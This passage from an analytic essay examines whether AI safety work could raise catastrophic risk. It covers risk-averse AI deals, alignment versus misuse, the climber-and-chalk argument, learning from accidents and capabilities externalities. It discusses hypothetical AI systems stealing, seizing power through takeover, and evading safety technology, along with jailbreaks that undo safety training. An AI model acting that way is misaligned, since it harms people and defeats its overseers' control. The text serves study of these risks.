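The researchers do have a test with "steal" options, defined as those an AI with α = 0.10 would choose. In their printed example, the steal option offers an 80% chance of at least $1,810 and a 6% chance of $10.50, while the alternative offers an 82% chance of $749. An AI with α = 0.01 cares mostly about its chance of getting a few hundred dollars, so it chooses the alternative. At α = 0.10, even $10.50 has a utility of 0.65, so the extra 6% chance makes the steal option better. But a risk-neutral AI would also choose the steal option, because its average payout is more than twice as high. We therefore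 can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model is too cautious or not cautious enough.

Training a model to be cautious might also change other traits, as training on insecure code did. Forethought raises the possibility that a model could learn to imitate people who are timid or full of regret. Dhoot and colleagues found only modest changes in power-seeking and little change in wealth-seeking, but all four models became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

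Impatience could undermine the deals that risk aversion is supposed to make possible. It often takes time to tell whether alignment research is good, so Forethought suggests paying for it years later. With a five-year wait and a discount rate of 10% a year, the $394 payment would have to rise to $633. At a rate of 50%, it would have to be almost $3,000. That is still cheap, but an impatient AI would also be more tempted to steal a small sum today. The test used written questions about preferences, so it doesn't show how much the models' discount rates changed or whether the models would act on them.

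## Arguments that safer systems can make catastrophe more likely or larger

Most of the side effects in earlier sections came from methods that worked imperfectly, such as a robust classifier that ignored changes that mattered and hardened chat models that refused harmless requests. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that safety work could also raise the risk of catastrophe by succeeding. An AI that reliably obeys could obey someone who wants to cause a disaster. Preventing small accidents could leave people unprepared for a large one. Research meant to make AI safer could also make it more capable, and so bring dangerous systems sooner. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too rough to test these arguments directly, so we have to check their premises one by one.

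### Obedience and misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They argue roughly as follows.

1. An AGI whose goals conflict with people's might seize power, since power is useful for almost any goal.
2. Alignment techniques reduce this danger by making the AI pursue the goals its operators choose.
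3. Some operators want to dominate or kill other people, and they could not carry out a plan with an AGI that ignored their instructions.
4. Alignment techniques therefore lower the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the meaning of "alignment", because an AI can be aligned with different groups. An AI that gave weight to everyone's interests, including those of a plan's victims, would refuse to help with the plan. Anthropic says it wants something like this. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a paper on interventions against both misalignment and misuse, quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which counts a global takeover by people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the worst outcomes.

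Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this point, so they argue from how the techniques work in practice. RLHF can train a model to follow one set of preferences as easily as another. Harmlessness training counters misuse, but a little further fine-tuning can undo it, as with the uncensored Mistral and Llama models described earlier.

How much a technique helps a malicious person depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can send a prompt can attempt a jailbreak. Retraining a model with human feedback requires permission to fine-tune it, and changing its internal activity requires access to the model itself. The developer has all this access, and everyone else gets it once the developer publishes the model's weights (its trained numbers).

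People have jailbroken models and removed their safety training, but it is much less clear whether alignment makes a catastrophe more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which people planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Neither found a significant difference in how workable the plans were, although the paper also cites later evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that newer models are more useful for such tasks.

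Even a large difference wouldn't establish the third premise, because these studies measure the effect of having a model at all. A better test would compare how far people get with the same model before and after alignment training, using a harmless task that needs similar skills.

### Weighing misuse against takeover

Inchul Yum, a philosopher, argued in 2024 that progress on alignment would probably make people less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum makes the wrong comparison. Yum weighs benefits of AI, such as better cancer detection, against harms such as wider surveillance, but most of these benefits and harms would arise with or without alignment research. Yum's list of harms also omits a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, the main harm alignment is supposed to prevent.

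What matters is the difference that alignment makes. Let Δm be the increase in the probability of a misuse catastrophe, and Δt the decrease in the probability of a takeover. With H for how bad each would be, alignment raises expected harm if

Δm × H(misuse) > Δt × H(takeover)

Suppose takeover and misuse are equally bad and never happen together. If a technique cuts the chance of takeover from 10% to 4% and raises the chance of misuse from 1% to 3%, the total chance of catastrophe falls from 11% to 7%. If it instead cuts the chance of takeover from 2% to 1%, with the same increase in misuse, the total rises from 3% to 4%. So people may disagree about alignment research only because they disagree about how likely takeover was in the first place, even if they agree about misuse.

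Yum thinks misaligned systems are often harmless, and gives the example of a virtual assistant that gives an unhelpful answer about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear takeover worry about advanced agents that are competent at something nobody intended. Nobody has measured Δm or Δt, and I can't see how anyone could measure either directly.

A test could still answer part of the question by measuring how much one technique reduces a model's misbehaviour and how much it helps a malicious user.

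Partial alignment could also be worse than either full alignment or none. An AI might follow instructions well enough to carry out a terrorist's plan, but not be reliable enough to refuse it or for people to rule out an AI takeover.

### Work that may escape the trade-off

Robustness research may avoid the problem because it makes a system's behaviour more stable without determining what that behaviour is. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for weapons, robustness makes those refusals harder to get around. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' defence against jailbreaks is some evidence for this.

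That protects against users, but not against a developer with bad intentions or a thief who retrains the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a perfectly robust system can't be redirected, which is dangerous if its original goals were bad. Corrigibility, meaning that people can correct an AI's goals from outside, lets a developer repair a bad goal but also lets whoever controls the AI install a bad one.

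They are more hopeful about governance. Less competition between developers, independent risk assessments before release and checks on customers' identities could plausibly reduce both takeover and misuse. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse the model.

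### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) describe a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It would improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that AI safety measures could likewise make a catastrophe worse if they delay it without preventing it.

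1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power at which we expect the first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.
5. We therefore shouldn't adopt the safety measures.

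They offer this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous later.

To see which premise matters most, suppose a fall from 4 feet does 1 unit of harm and a fall from 40 feet does 100. The climber first falls from 4 feet without chalk, but reaches 40 feet with it.

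| What else is true | Expected harm without chalk | Expected harm with chalk |
|---|---|---|
| She is certain to fall, and her first fall ends the climbing | 1 | 100 |
| With chalk, she has a 50% chance of reaching the top safely | 1 | 50 |
| With chalk, she has a 99.5% chance of reaching the top safely | 1 | 0.5 |
| She is certain to fall, but padding cuts the harm of the high fall to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
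| After a low fall she always climbs again, and falls from 40 feet | 101 | 100 |
| After a low fall she gives up 5% of the time, and otherwise falls from 40 feet | 96 | 100 |

The argument depends less on certain failure than it seems to, since using chalk is still the worse choice when the climber has a 50% chance of reaching the top. The fifth row is a bigger problem, because the climber is still certain to fall and higher falls are still worse, yet chalk is now the better choice. The difference is that the low fall doesn't prevent the high one. The second premise, that a later first failure makes the whole outcome worse, therefore holds only if an early failure stops or changes what happens next.

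Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, saving it makes the first attack larger, but we should obviously save it. They reply that with AI, the later disasters aren't certain, and an early disaster might make later ones less likely.

That reply is reasonable, and it shows what the argument needs. Let d be the harm of an early failure, D the harm of a later catastrophe, and f the chance of that catastrophe if nothing changes. Suppose that the early failure would reduce f by a share r, because people learn from it, and that a safety measure prevents the early failure and reduces f by a share s. Expected harm is d + (1 − r)fD without the measure and (1 − s)fD with it. The measure therefore raises expected harm only if

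(r − s) × f × D > d

Suppose d is 10,000 deaths, D is 8 billion and f is 5%. If r is one percentage point higher than s, preventing the early failure saves 10,000 people but leads to an expected 4 million more deaths later. If s is one point higher than r, prevention saves the 10,000 and an expected 4 million more. Because D is so much larger than d, whether prevention saves lives overall depends almost entirely on whether the lessons from the failure would reduce the chance of catastrophe more than the safety measure does, and nobody knows whether they would.

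### Whether failure is certain, and how bad it has to be

A small risk that never shrinks eventually makes failure almost certain. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without a failure is about 0.004%. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance of ever failing stays below 10%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that risk will fall fast enough, because safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and preventing harm takes much more precision than causing it. Even if AI helps with safety, they expect occasional periods when the dangers outpace the safety measures. Their pessimism rests on these arguments rather than on an observed failure rate. Records of serious incidents and near misses as systems become more capable would be better evidence, although a falling rate of small incidents might not mean that large ones are becoming less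 likely.

In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, one commenter objects that the paper overlooks the safety measure many people most want, which is to pause or halt AI development. That measure would not make an eventual failure more severe, because it would keep AI systems from becoming more powerful.

Safety measures can also limit the damage, as the padding does in the table. Cappelen and colleagues admit that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because they make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. But they warn that such measures could spread failures out over time, which matters if damage grows quickly. Suppose damage equals the square of the year in which AI fails. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm, while an equal chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but does 41 units on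 average. A measure that spread failures out in this way but also halved the damage would reduce that average to 20.5, so we would need to know both effects to say whether the measure helped.

### What people learn from accidents

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue in *AI Survival Stories* that early accidents could help prevent a larger catastrophe. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city, so nobody sees a reason to halt development. In 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have banned further research in time.

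The historical evidence that accidents stop or slow dangerous technologies is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island made it harder to build nuclear reactors in the US, although it injured nobody. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, but neither has led to comparable bans. The number of deaths is evidently a poor guide to the response. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that an AI accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and no simple fix would have prevented it.

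Engineers may also learn less from AI failures than from other accidents. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, contrasts AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, after which NASA's engineers could identify exactly what had gone wrong and fix it. If developers can't explain why an AI misbehaved, they may fix only the visible symptom and carry on.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban, so a safety system that stops an attack and leaves a convincing public record of it could provide much of the same warning as a successful attack, without the deaths. They recommend preparing to use accidents to win support for a ban, and stress in their responses to critics that this doesn't mean causing accidents.

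Their view still has an awkward consequence for policy. They say people who accept it may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident over licensing models in advance, because licensing prevents more accidents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour risk assessments before release because they expect such assessments to reduce both takeover and misuse. Studies of how governments responded to accidents and near misses of different sizes could help settle the disagreement.

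### Safety research that makes AI more capable

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned of another side effect, which they called "capabilities externalities".

1. Work that improves a safety metric often improves general ability too.
2. More capable systems can do more damage, by accident or in the wrong hands.
3. Such work can therefore bring dangerous systems sooner, and may not reduce the total risk.

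Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is training on human preferences. People prefer smarter answers, so a model trained to please them may also become smarter. Training a model to be truthful may have the same effect, because one way to say fewer false things is to know more. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't claim that ability is always bad for safety, since a more capable system can also avoid mistakes. They ask researchers to measure both safety and ability, and to prefer methods that improve safety with little effect on ability.

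In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores follow ability. They combined chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then calculated that score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark. A higher safety score is better in all the results selected here.

| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
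|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report better scores on those benchmarks and call it progress on safety, while the model also learned more about biological weapons.

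These correlations support the second premise better than the first. They show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, but this doesn't mean that safety work makes models more capable. To test whether it does, researchers have to apply a safety method to one model and measure its abilities before and after. Several methods in earlier sections, such as SecAlign and the robust training of image classifiers, reduced ability.

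More recent results also suggest that safety and capability can vary independently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks across 21 models from 2024–25. Half of the models scored on the jailbreak test refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish between them, but models of similar capability also differed in safety on other tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tracked capability alongside ten alignment failures, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked. Its capability tests covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so they could have missed changes in other capabilities.

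Even a safety method that increases capability can be worth using. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a model in which a developer is safe as long as the level of capability it can handle safely stays above the level it has reached. In that model, research that raises the safe level by three units and the actual level by one widens the margin by two, while research that raises the safe level by one and the actual level by two narrows it. These units are hypothetical, and nobody has a scale that measures both levels.

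The claim that safety research brings dangerous systems sooner is the hardest to test, because it depends on what other researchers would have done. If a safety team publishes a training method in January that a rival would have found in March, it has brought the method forward by two months. Cases where several groups found the same method independently would give some idea of the usual gap. A company might also release a model earlier because safety work made it seem trustworthy, even if that work didn't make the model more capable. Good average test results can encourage early release when they hide failures in some cases. Internal records of why companies released models when they did would be the most direct evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.
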